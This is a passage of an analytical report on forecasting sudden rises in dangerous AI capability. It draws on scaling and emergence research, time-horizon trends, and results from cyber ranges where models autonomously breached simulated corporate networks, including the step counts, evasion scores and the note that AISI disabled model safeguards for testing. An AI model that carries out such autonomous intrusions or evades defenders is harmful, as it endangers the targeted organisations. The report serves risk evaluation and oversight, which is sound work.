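The objection about tokens is weaker. Counting changed tokens is a poor way to measure arithmetic skill, but it is enough to show that something in the models was improving before the pass rate moved. For harm, though, strict marking is often right, since an attacker gains nothing from software that almost breaks into a network. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore give a reason to think that someone who measured the hidden score could have foreseen sudden success, but no reason to think the success is unreal.

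### Jumps that survive better marking

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some jumps that remained under a continuous measure, which marking alone would not explain. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. They plotted the results against pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text, rather than size. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size.

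On eight of the 12 sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, all three models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. To rule out an effect of marking, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures, the probability a model gave to the right option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of its probabilities. Both showed the change at about the same loss. (The Brier score also improved somewhat before that point, but they note that this need not reflect progress on the task.)

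The remaining threshold marks where improvement begins, and the researchers describe performance as climbing gradually once loss falls below 2.2. Emanuel's hurricane curve has the same shape. A developer who watched only the exam scores would have had no warning before the ability began to appear, but one who kept testing would have seen it grow. The 2.2 figure also applies to only one mixture of training text and one model design. Berti and colleagues cite later work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in their emergent abilities.

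Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the model's initial settings and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit problems. They used hundreds of seeds for each network size, and at many sizes the results fell into two clusters, runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and runs that had not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually for the most part, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

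This matters because developers normally train one model at each size. Suppose the chance that a run learns some skill is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes. The average over many runs rises steadily, but each model either has the skill or lacks it. In 64% of cases, the skill will first appear in the second or third model and stay, so it will seem to emerge at a particular size. In 20% of cases, a larger model will lack a skill that a smaller one had.

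Training large language models hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues used a small one, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last layers at random 80 times and trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, the runs split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher. With a version of the model three times as large, the runs no longer split at 10%. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so strict marking cannot have created them. But the failed runs had mostly failed to learn the multiple-choice format, which is very different from failing to learn a dangerous skill.

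They also found one change that was abrupt across all seeds. No addition network succeeded below a minimum size, but once networks had three layers, some runs succeeded very well. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A skill can thus become possible at a much smaller size than the one at which it appears in a single series of models.

Other recent work looks for phase transitions, a physics term for changes such as freezing, in which a small change in conditions reorganises a whole system. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies fell below a critical share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. A similar transition appeared as model size grew, and both showed up in a continuous measure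 of error. Gu and colleagues explain that a model of a given size can store a limited amount, and training uses that capacity where it reduces error most. This gives a mechanism for a real jump, at least in the recall of rare facts.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and report an abrupt change from fragments to proper words early in training. The change was not visible in the usual loss curves. A result from one model this small is weak evidence about systems many thousands of times larger.

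Sun and Wang (2025) looked at 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. Scores rose and sometimes fell with model size, but gradually, with no sharp transition on any benchmark. This is good evidence that models do not all jump in ability at the same size. It is weaker evidence about individual models, because pooling thousands of models that jump at different sizes would also produce a gradual curve.

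Part of the dispute is over the word "emergence". In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out that in the science of complex systems, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a new and simpler description predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics does for a mass of molecules. This change need not be abrupt, and an abrupt rise on a benchmark doesn't show that it has happened. For a damage function, the abruptness of the rise is what matters, whether or not the model has reorganised in this way.

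The two camps' findings conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that strict marking can make steady gains look like a sudden rise, and that it did so in some of the best-known cases. Du and colleagues showed that some abilities do have a real starting point. Zhao and colleagues showed that performance can jump within a single series of models while the chance of success changes gradually. None of these experiments measured a dangerous ability in a leading model.

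### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Forecasters who think a steadily rising score lies behind a pass rate should try to measure that score. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) do this with solutions written by experts, either people or stronger AI models. They feed each solution through the model under study and record, at each token, how much probability the model gave the expert's token, how highly it ranked that token and how uncertain its prediction was. They average ten such measures in eight ways each, which gives 80 proxy metrics. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps when shown the earlier ones.

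Patel and colleagues first used the proxies to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, always testing on benchmarks they had not used to choose the proxies. These rankings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' true performance, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text. No single proxy did nearly as well as a combination. The researchers then forecast a model's accuracy later in training from its early stages, over an 18-fold increase in computing power, with about half the error of forecasts based on loss or computing power alone.

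An 18-fold increase would add about 0.5 to the capability score at the rate Ho and colleagues found for the Llama models, which is roughly half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That much warning would be useful to a developer in the middle of a training run. But the 18 models in the ranking test had at most 70 billion parameters, and the method needs expert solutions, which exist for olympiad problems. In fields where current models are not yet competent, Patel and colleagues suggest that specialists working with AI could write the solutions. For a new kind of weapon, that would mean producing the instructions a safety team wants to keep from spreading. Patel and colleagues also cite Lourie and colleagues (2025), who found that only a minority of the scaling laws for particular tasks extrapolate reliably.

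Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looks inside the model for an early sign of induction, a simple form of copying. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". Researchers already knew that a simpler component, which attends to the previous token, forms first. Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random seeds, and in every one the component appeared before the ability did. The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ordered the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

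Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs of a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. In a harder test, which checked for false alarms, Howe built a language in which the early component was useful for other reasons and trained 10 networks that could not acquire induction. The simple rule raised a false alarm in all 10. A rule that also required an early sign in the model's behaviour raised none.

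There is little basis yet for expecting the same proportion to hold in a three-month training run, where 15% would be about two weeks of notice, enough to pause and test. Howe limits the claim to small models and to named abilities whose internal precursor is already known, so a developer wanting such an alarm for cyberattacks would first have to discover what precedes that skill inside a model. In separate experiments on simpler tasks, forecasters tuned on ordinary runs gave much less warning, or none, when Howe changed the training method, and companies change their methods with every generation. In checks on three families of public language models, the precursor did appear before the ability each time, but there were too few comparable runs to test forecasts for individual runs.

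### Trends in time horizons

Most forecasts of leading models rely on a cruder trend, the growth of time horizons over calendar time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% time horizon on its tasks, mostly in software, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates show faster growth. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of some older models and raised those of some recent ones.

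For hacking, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 80% horizons on self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons doubled every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

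AISI does not know whether these two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and it can hardly tell from its tests, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The two models are clearly above the earlier trend, but how far above is unknown. The earlier trend is more reliable, since leaving out any one model changes the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0.

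METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the longest horizon of a public model is up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Progress is less impressive where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast for checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to a threat that depends on choosing a promising line of research.

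The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. At 3.6 months per doubling, a shift that large would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

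Forecasts based on a good trend can still be wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, when the best model's horizon was about five. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. However, the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours in November is close to her original forecast, although the tasks had changed by then.

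None of these trends shows how capability depends on scale, because a graph over time can bend for other reasons. One may be AI's own contribution to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes much of a recent speed-up to that contribution.

### From unreliable to reliable, in months

A time horizon is one point on a curve, and the rest of the curve shows how gradually success falls off as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian set out the formula that METR originally fitted for each model:

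ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a − b log₂(t)

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, p is the model's chance of success, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The number a is higher for more capable models, and b sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1 and the left side is zero. At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 and the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/b doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

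METR's original paper found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5 fits this pattern, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so b is about 0.6, and each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by almost half.

Multiplying these doublings by the doubling time converts them into months. If today's best model succeeds half the time at tasks of a given length, models will succeed 80% of the time at those tasks once the 80% horizon has grown fivefold, which takes 2.3 doubling times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports very similar trends for the two horizons, so the same doubling time can be used for both. The table also applies the formula to wider ranges, including the rise from 10% to 90% used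 earlier to measure width.

| Doubling time | From 50% to 80% | From 20% to 80% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR, 2019–2025) | 16 months | 33 months | 52 months |
| 4.2 months (AISI's reading of METR's data since late 2024) | 10 months | 20 months | 31 months |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 8 months | 17 months | 26 months |

At the current pace, models take about eight months to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to doing so fairly reliably, and well over a year to get there from occasional success. Several new models usually come out in that time. By this formula, even the surprising step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which raised the time horizon from five hours to about 12, would have raised the success rate on five-hour tasks only from 50% to 68%. On this evidence, a developer who tests each new model should see the rise coming. The same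 rise took twice as long at the old rate, though, so the warning time is getting shorter.

Very high reliability is further off. The formula puts the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many additional very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

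The estimate of eight months depends on a smooth formula that does not fit everywhere. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. A small change in the success rate there can move the horizon by many minutes, which would also change the factor of five.

A more serious problem is that the formula describes a whole class of tasks rather than any single task. When Nguyen and Fithian looked at one AI's repeated attempts at the same task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, while the simple formula predicts about 60%. A 50% success rate at some length therefore largely reflects a mixture of tasks that the model nearly always solves and tasks that it nearly always fails. A single task may switch from failure to success between two releases, but the class as a whole takes eight months because its tasks switch at different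 times. The levee with an unknown breaking point had a wide fragility curve for a similar reason. A developer can use the trend to help predict when models will manage most attacks of a given length, but it is much less useful for predicting when one particular attack will become possible.

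## Why steady gains can produce sudden success

An attack on a company's network is a chain of steps, and an intruder who gets stuck near the end has usually gained little. The chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances of completing each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here n is the number of steps, p₁ is the chance that the first step works, and each later p is the chance that its step works if all the earlier ones have. The formula holds even when the steps affect one another, because each later p is conditional on the earlier successes. Anterola and colleagues use it for the success rate in their estimate of expected harm.

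When an attack requires many steps, their success rates multiply, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the attack. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps. A model that completes each step 90% of the time completes the attack only 3% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 19%, at 98% it is 52%, and at 99% it is 72%. Tests of single steps would show a strong model becoming slightly stronger, while its completion rate rose from almost nothing to nearly three quarters. The strict marking described in the previous section applies here to the attacker as well.

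*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate how many steps a model can complete in a row. The length at which it has a 50% chance of success is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is its reliability on each step. This gives about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 14 at 95%, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. Improving from 98% to 99% therefore roughly doubles the length of task the model can finish, even though one percentage point looks like a poor return on a new model.

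Whether the rise counts as sudden again depends on how the horizontal axis is scaled. For the 32-step attack to go from 10% to 90% success, the reliability of each step has to rise from 93.1% to 99.7%. That is less than seven percentage points, but it requires the error rate per step to fall from 6.9% to 0.33%, a factor of 21. A developer who halves the error rate with every new model would need four to five models to achieve this. The factor is about 20 for 10 steps and 22 for 100 steps, so a longer chain delays the rise but barely changes its speed. Multiplication alone therefore produces a long period of failure followed by a climb over several releases, and a climb within one release requires some additional cause.

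### Retries, other routes and recovery

One such thing is the chance to retry a failed step. If a model completes a step 90% of the time and can make a second, independent attempt after a failure, it gets past that step 99% of the time. The table shows how retrying steps affects the 32-step attack, and compares this with starting the whole attack afresh up to ten times.

| Success per step | One pass, no retries | One retry allowed at each step | At least one success in ten whole attacks |
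|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 88% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% | 99.9% |

Retries let weaker models succeed, and they also make the success rate rise over fewer releases. If a model can retry each step once, a step stops the attack only when both tries fail, so halving the error rate per try cuts the chance of being stopped there to a quarter. To raise the overall success rate from 10% to 90%, the error rate per try has to fall by a factor of 4.6 instead of 21, which takes a little over two halvings.

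Real second attempts are less useful than this, because the model often fails again for the same reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at one task usually either all succeed or all fail, which suggests that a model lacking some piece of knowledge will not acquire it by trying again.

A different route helps more in that case. Anterola and colleagues give the formula for an attacker who needs only one of two independent ways into a network:

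chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If an attacker has two independent routes into a target, each with a 30% chance of working, the attacker gets in 51% of the time. Adding routes raises the chance of success, while adding required steps lowers it unless the new step is certain to work. How an attack's chance of success rises with capability depends on how many routes and required steps the target has.

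Models can also notice and repair their mistakes, and the software around them can help. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that splits a long task into subtasks, has a model attempt each one, and records it as done only after a separate check. With the same underlying model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, completion rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on one benchmark of long tasks, from 69.7% to 77.2% on another, and from 2.8% to 8.3% on a third. These were ordinary computing tasks, not attacks, but the results show that completion rates for long chains of steps can rise substantially after a model has been trained, and that people other than its developer could raise them.

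### One stubborn step

Steps are rarely equally hard. Suppose that 31 of the 32 steps work 99% of the time and the last works 10% of the time. The attack then succeeds 7% of the time. Making all the easy steps perfect would raise this only to 10%, but raising the hard step to 90% would bring it to 66%. While one step usually fails, progress on the others hardly changes the completion rate, but that progress matters much more once the hard step works. The curve for the whole attack therefore has nearly the same shape as the curve for the hard step, so success will rise gradually if a model learns that step gradually.

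The AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something like this on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The failure therefore gave little information about its skill with industrial systems. A newer version of the same model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it.

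Biological misuse has a more lasting bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues distinguish information barriers, which language models mainly lower, from barriers that are physical or depend on hands-on skill. If the physical barriers alone stopped 95% of attempts, perfect information could never raise the success rate above 5%. Most existing tests focus on knowledge, so scores could rise steeply while harm barely increased. Harm could still rise suddenly if an advance lowered the physical barriers, because the other barriers would already be low.

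Skills that succeed when tested one by one can still fail in combination. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about robots, for which a later action may be possible only if earlier ones have left objects in the right state. The formula therefore needs the probability that each step succeeds given that the earlier steps did, and a test that starts every step from a tidy position may overstate that probability.

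*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive cyber skills, allows a rough comparison of single skills with whole operations. The average score on simulated network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, and the score on finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%. On multi-stage scenarios, which require planning and recovery from failures, the average rose from 27% to 59%. If each scenario were a long chain of equally hard steps, that increase would mean an error rate per step about 2.5 times lower, whatever the number of steps. As the product formula predicts, small gains near the top of the single-skill scale accompanied a doubling of the score for whole operations.

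Evasion, the third skill that Irregular measured, rose only from 51% to 52%. If an attack required a model to stay hidden and the model managed this half the time, the attack could succeed at most half the time, however good the model was at everything else. This is only an illustration, because a model that always evades some defences and never evades others could also average 52%.

### Steps and completions on The Last Ones

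The 32-step corporate attack mentioned in earlier sections is AISI's range The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI records how many steps each model completes as well as whether it finishes, so the range directly tests whether steady progress along a chain can produce sudden success at the end.

The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that all the steps are equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. If p is the chance of completing each step, the average number of steps completed is p + p² + … + p³². An average of 16 steps implies that p is about 95.3%, and a model with that reliability would finish the whole chain 22% of the time.

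| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions | Completion rate if all steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | almost 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15 | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 46% |
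| Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | – |

Anterola and colleagues credit GPT-5.5 with 2 completions in 10 attempts, based on OpenAI's own report, while AISI gives 3 in 10. They also list 22 steps and 6 completions for Mythos Preview, but AISI reported the 22 steps for the earlier version, which finished 3 times. The early zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because AISI gave models different numbers of tokens. GPT-4o had at most 10 million per attempt. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex had only five attempts each with the full 100 million, and a model that fails all five could still have a true success rate of up to 52%.

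The pattern fits the idea fairly well. Average progress rose from 11 to 16 to 22 steps, while completions stayed at zero and then appeared. Opus 4.6 would have seemed incapable if judged only by completions, but it got halfway on average, which might have suggested that a full success was close. If its true completion rate had been 22%, it would still have failed all ten attempts about 9% of the time.

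However, the equal-steps calculation overestimates success. For Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview together, it predicts about 11 completions in 30 attempts, but there were only five or six. A likely reason is that some late steps are harder than the rest, so many runs get far along the chain and stop there. Folkerts and colleagues (2026), cited by Anterola and colleagues, found that two phases of the attack act as bottlenecks. Some runs may also have stopped only because they ran out of tokens. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

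The jump is less certain than it looks from the scores alone. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview were equally good, one of them would get all three successes in their combined 20 attempts about a fifth of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview is even weaker evidence, since more than a third of the time two equally good versions would differ by at least that much. Only the difference between Opus 4.6's zero and the later version's six is unlikely to be chance, with a probability of about 1% if the models were equally good. The first version of Mythos Preview scored between them, which is what a steep but continuous rise would produce.

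The Last Ones is also easier than most real targets. The attacker starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can retry freely. AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview results that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether it could also attack well-defended ones.

### From no successes to nothing but successes

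AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that building it took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The designers planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

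The results in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) are about as close to a step as a test can show. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Even allowing for chance, 11 successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 72% under the test's conditions.

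A uniform improvement in reliability does not easily explain why GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72% of the time on Zero Energy when GPT-5.6 Sol never did. On Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, the improvement between the two models was equivalent to errors becoming about 2.5 times rarer. For the same improvement to bring GPT-6 Astra to 72% on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol would already have had to succeed about 44% of the time. A better explanation is that GPT-6 Astra could complete a hard step that had blocked GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. On a network with no planted route, original research may be the step that all the others depend on.

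Time limits may account for part of the jump. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's comment that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A model slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor would need nearly five days, and whether it passed would depend on when the testers stopped it. Time and cost also still show a difference between the two Astra models after the completion rate has reached its maximum, so they are better measures of how fast the underlying ability is growing.

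AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details but effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold, so the error removed or eased the first step in the formula. If getting that foothold from outside worked half the time, the full attack would succeed half as often. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

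The simulated network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it for intruders. Against a live security team, an attacker would also have to stay undetected, which was the skill that had not improved on Irregular's tests. The simulated network is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but less to work through. AISI calls the results a lower bound on the models' abilities, because models that passed a test might also have passed a harder one.

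The same change of model produced a much smaller rise on a more varied set of targets. Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, also with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. One new model release can make a single safe network vulnerable while most others stay as they were.

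### Acting on the first success

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a company to strengthen its safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. The model would have a budget of 100 million tokens, and the test setup and number of attempts would be fixed in advance. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have met this condition in April 2026. The rule is meant to inform where companies set their thresholds and would not by itself determine whether they may release a model.

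They prefer a yes-or-no line to a specific rate, such as 5%, because anyone who proposes 5% has to defend it against 3% and 10%. They also argue that the line marks a real change, because no model before 2026 had completed the range, and that OpenAI and AISI independently considered the first completions significant. The argument does not depend on their dollar estimates of harm.

To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter, Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to the lower end of an exact confidence interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. The trigger operates when this lower end is above zero. But after one success in n attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is

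1 − 0.975^(1/n)

which is above zero for every n. With ten attempts it is 0.25%. The reason is simple: a model whose true success rate is zero can never succeed, so one success is enough to rule zero out. The condition therefore amounts to "at least one success", and the interval adds no protection against a lucky run. Protection would require a lower end above some positive figure. If that figure were 5%, a model would have to succeed three times in ten, but then someone would have to defend the 5%.

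| True completion rate | Chance of at least one success in ten | Chance of at least three in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% |

Choosing the number of attempts for the yes-or-no line also sets a rate, even if nobody writes it down. With ten attempts, a model has an even chance of setting off the trigger if its true rate is about 7%. With 100 attempts, the figure is 0.7%. Anterola and colleagues are right to insist on fixing the number of attempts beforehand, because a company could otherwise stop testing while the count was still zero.

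For an early warning, missing a capable model is usually worse than reacting to a lucky one. A lucky success still proves that the model can complete the attack, whereas ten attempts will miss a model with a true success rate of 5% about 60% of the time. A trigger at the first success is therefore defensible, and more attempts would improve it. There is less reason to think that the first success marks a sudden change in capability, because ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of about 30%, and the step counts show that models were getting further through the attack well before any completed it. A company that also set a trigger at, say, an average of half the steps would have had a warning from Opus 4.6 in February, two months before the first completions.

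Giving every model the same token budget makes their results comparable, but attackers have no reason to stay within it. A model that scores zero at that budget may still carry out the attack with a larger one. The budget would have to rise as tokens become cheaper for the test to keep measuring what an attacker can afford.

Leading models have now passed this line, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Anterola and colleagues anticipated this and made it the lowest of several levels, with higher ones for finding software flaws without help and for breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. They propose tracking the discovery of flaws separately from the writing of programs that exploit them, because the two skills advance at different speeds. In one outside analysis they cite, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, but its advantage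 in finding flaws on a fixed budget was less clear. Measuring the skills separately could show which one is limiting a whole attack, and so which improvement would most raise its chance of success.

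## Why harm summed over many attackers is smoother

A cyber range tests a model against one network, but the harm from a model depends on everyone who uses it and everyone they attack. GPT-6 Astra succeeded consistently on Zero Energy but not on most of Irregular's more varied targets. When targets can be breached at different levels of capability, the separate jumps in harm add up to a gradual rise.

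### Adding up many thresholds

Suppose each of 1,000 firms loses nothing until attackers have a model whose time horizon reaches that firm's threshold, and then loses $1 million. Each firm's damage function is then a step. The table shows the total loss if every threshold is 8 hours, and if the thresholds follow the lognormal curve from earthquake engineering with a median of 8 hours. The parameter β measures how much the thresholds differ between firms.

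| Time horizon | All firms at 8 hours | Firms differ, β = 0.6 | Firms differ more, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $0 | $0.3 million | $42 million |
| 2 hours | $0 | $10 million | $124 million |
| 4 hours | $0 | $124 million | $282 million |
| 8 hours | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| 16 hours | $1 billion | $876 million | $718 million |
| 32 hours | $1 billion | $990 million | $876 million |

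With β = 0.6, about two thirds of the firms give way at time horizons between 4.4 and 14.6 hours. Each firm gives way abruptly, but total harm rises over several doublings of the time horizon.

At any level of capability, the slope of total harm is the number of firms whose thresholds lie there multiplied by the loss per firm. Total harm therefore jumps only if many thresholds, or a few very costly ones, are close together. For example, if 400 of the firms used the same remote-access software and a model became able to break it at 8 hours, total harm would jump by $400 million, however varied the other 600 firms were.

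Real firms may not fail at one exact level, but this changes the total very little. If each firm's chance of a loss follows a lognormal curve of width β(own), and the midpoints of those curves have a spread of β(spread), the total follows a lognormal curve with

β(total) = √( β(own)² + β(spread)² )

With a width of 0.1 for each firm and a spread of 0.6 between firms, the total has a width of 0.61. Nearly all of that comes from differences between firms, so we could infer almost nothing about the shape of the total from proof that every network fails abruptly. Differences between attackers add more width. If attackers choose targets at random and their skill varies as much as the firms' defences, the time horizon has to grow nearly ninefold to take the total from 10% to 90% of its maximum, compared with less than fivefold if all attackers are equally skilled.

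### The dispute over low doses

Toxicologists have argued for decades about whether radiation and cancer-causing chemicals have a safe dose. Each person may be able to tolerate some exposure, because the body repairs small injuries, but a threshold for each person does not imply one for the population.

The best-known argument for this comes from Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976), in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes and their implications for low dose risk assessment*. Cancer occurs even without the exposure a regulator is worried about, so some process that leads to it is already under way. They showed that if the exposure adds to that process, the extra risk at low doses is proportional to the dose under almost any model of how cancer develops. The US National Research Council took up this argument, known as additivity to background, in 2009.

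The reasoning takes one line of calculus. Let F(x) be the risk of cancer when the process has reached level x, b the background level and d the added dose. Then

extra risk = F(b + d) − F(b) ≈ F′(b) × d

If F is smooth and rising at b, this is a straight line through zero for small d. Nobody starts from zero, so it doesn't matter if F is almost flat there.

For example, let F(x) = x²/10,000 and let the background level be 10, which gives a background risk of 1%. A dose of 1 adds 0.21% and a dose of 0.1 adds 0.020%, so cutting the dose tenfold cuts the extra risk about tenfold. With no background, the same doses would give risks of 0.01% and 0.0001%, a hundredfold difference, and the smaller dose would look harmless. Crump and colleagues also found that, in models where cancer develops in several stages, a straight-line estimate of the extra risk must be quite accurate as long as that risk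 is below the background risk. In the example above, when the extra risk equals the background's 1%, the straight line gives 0.83%.

The argument can also hold when each individual has a hard threshold. Suppose each of a million people falls ill only if their total burden of damage passes 100 units. If 2,000 of them already have burdens between 99 and 100, one extra unit for everyone makes those 2,000 people ill, and a tenth of a unit makes about 200 ill. The number of people who fall ill rises gradually with the added burden because some people are always just below the threshold.

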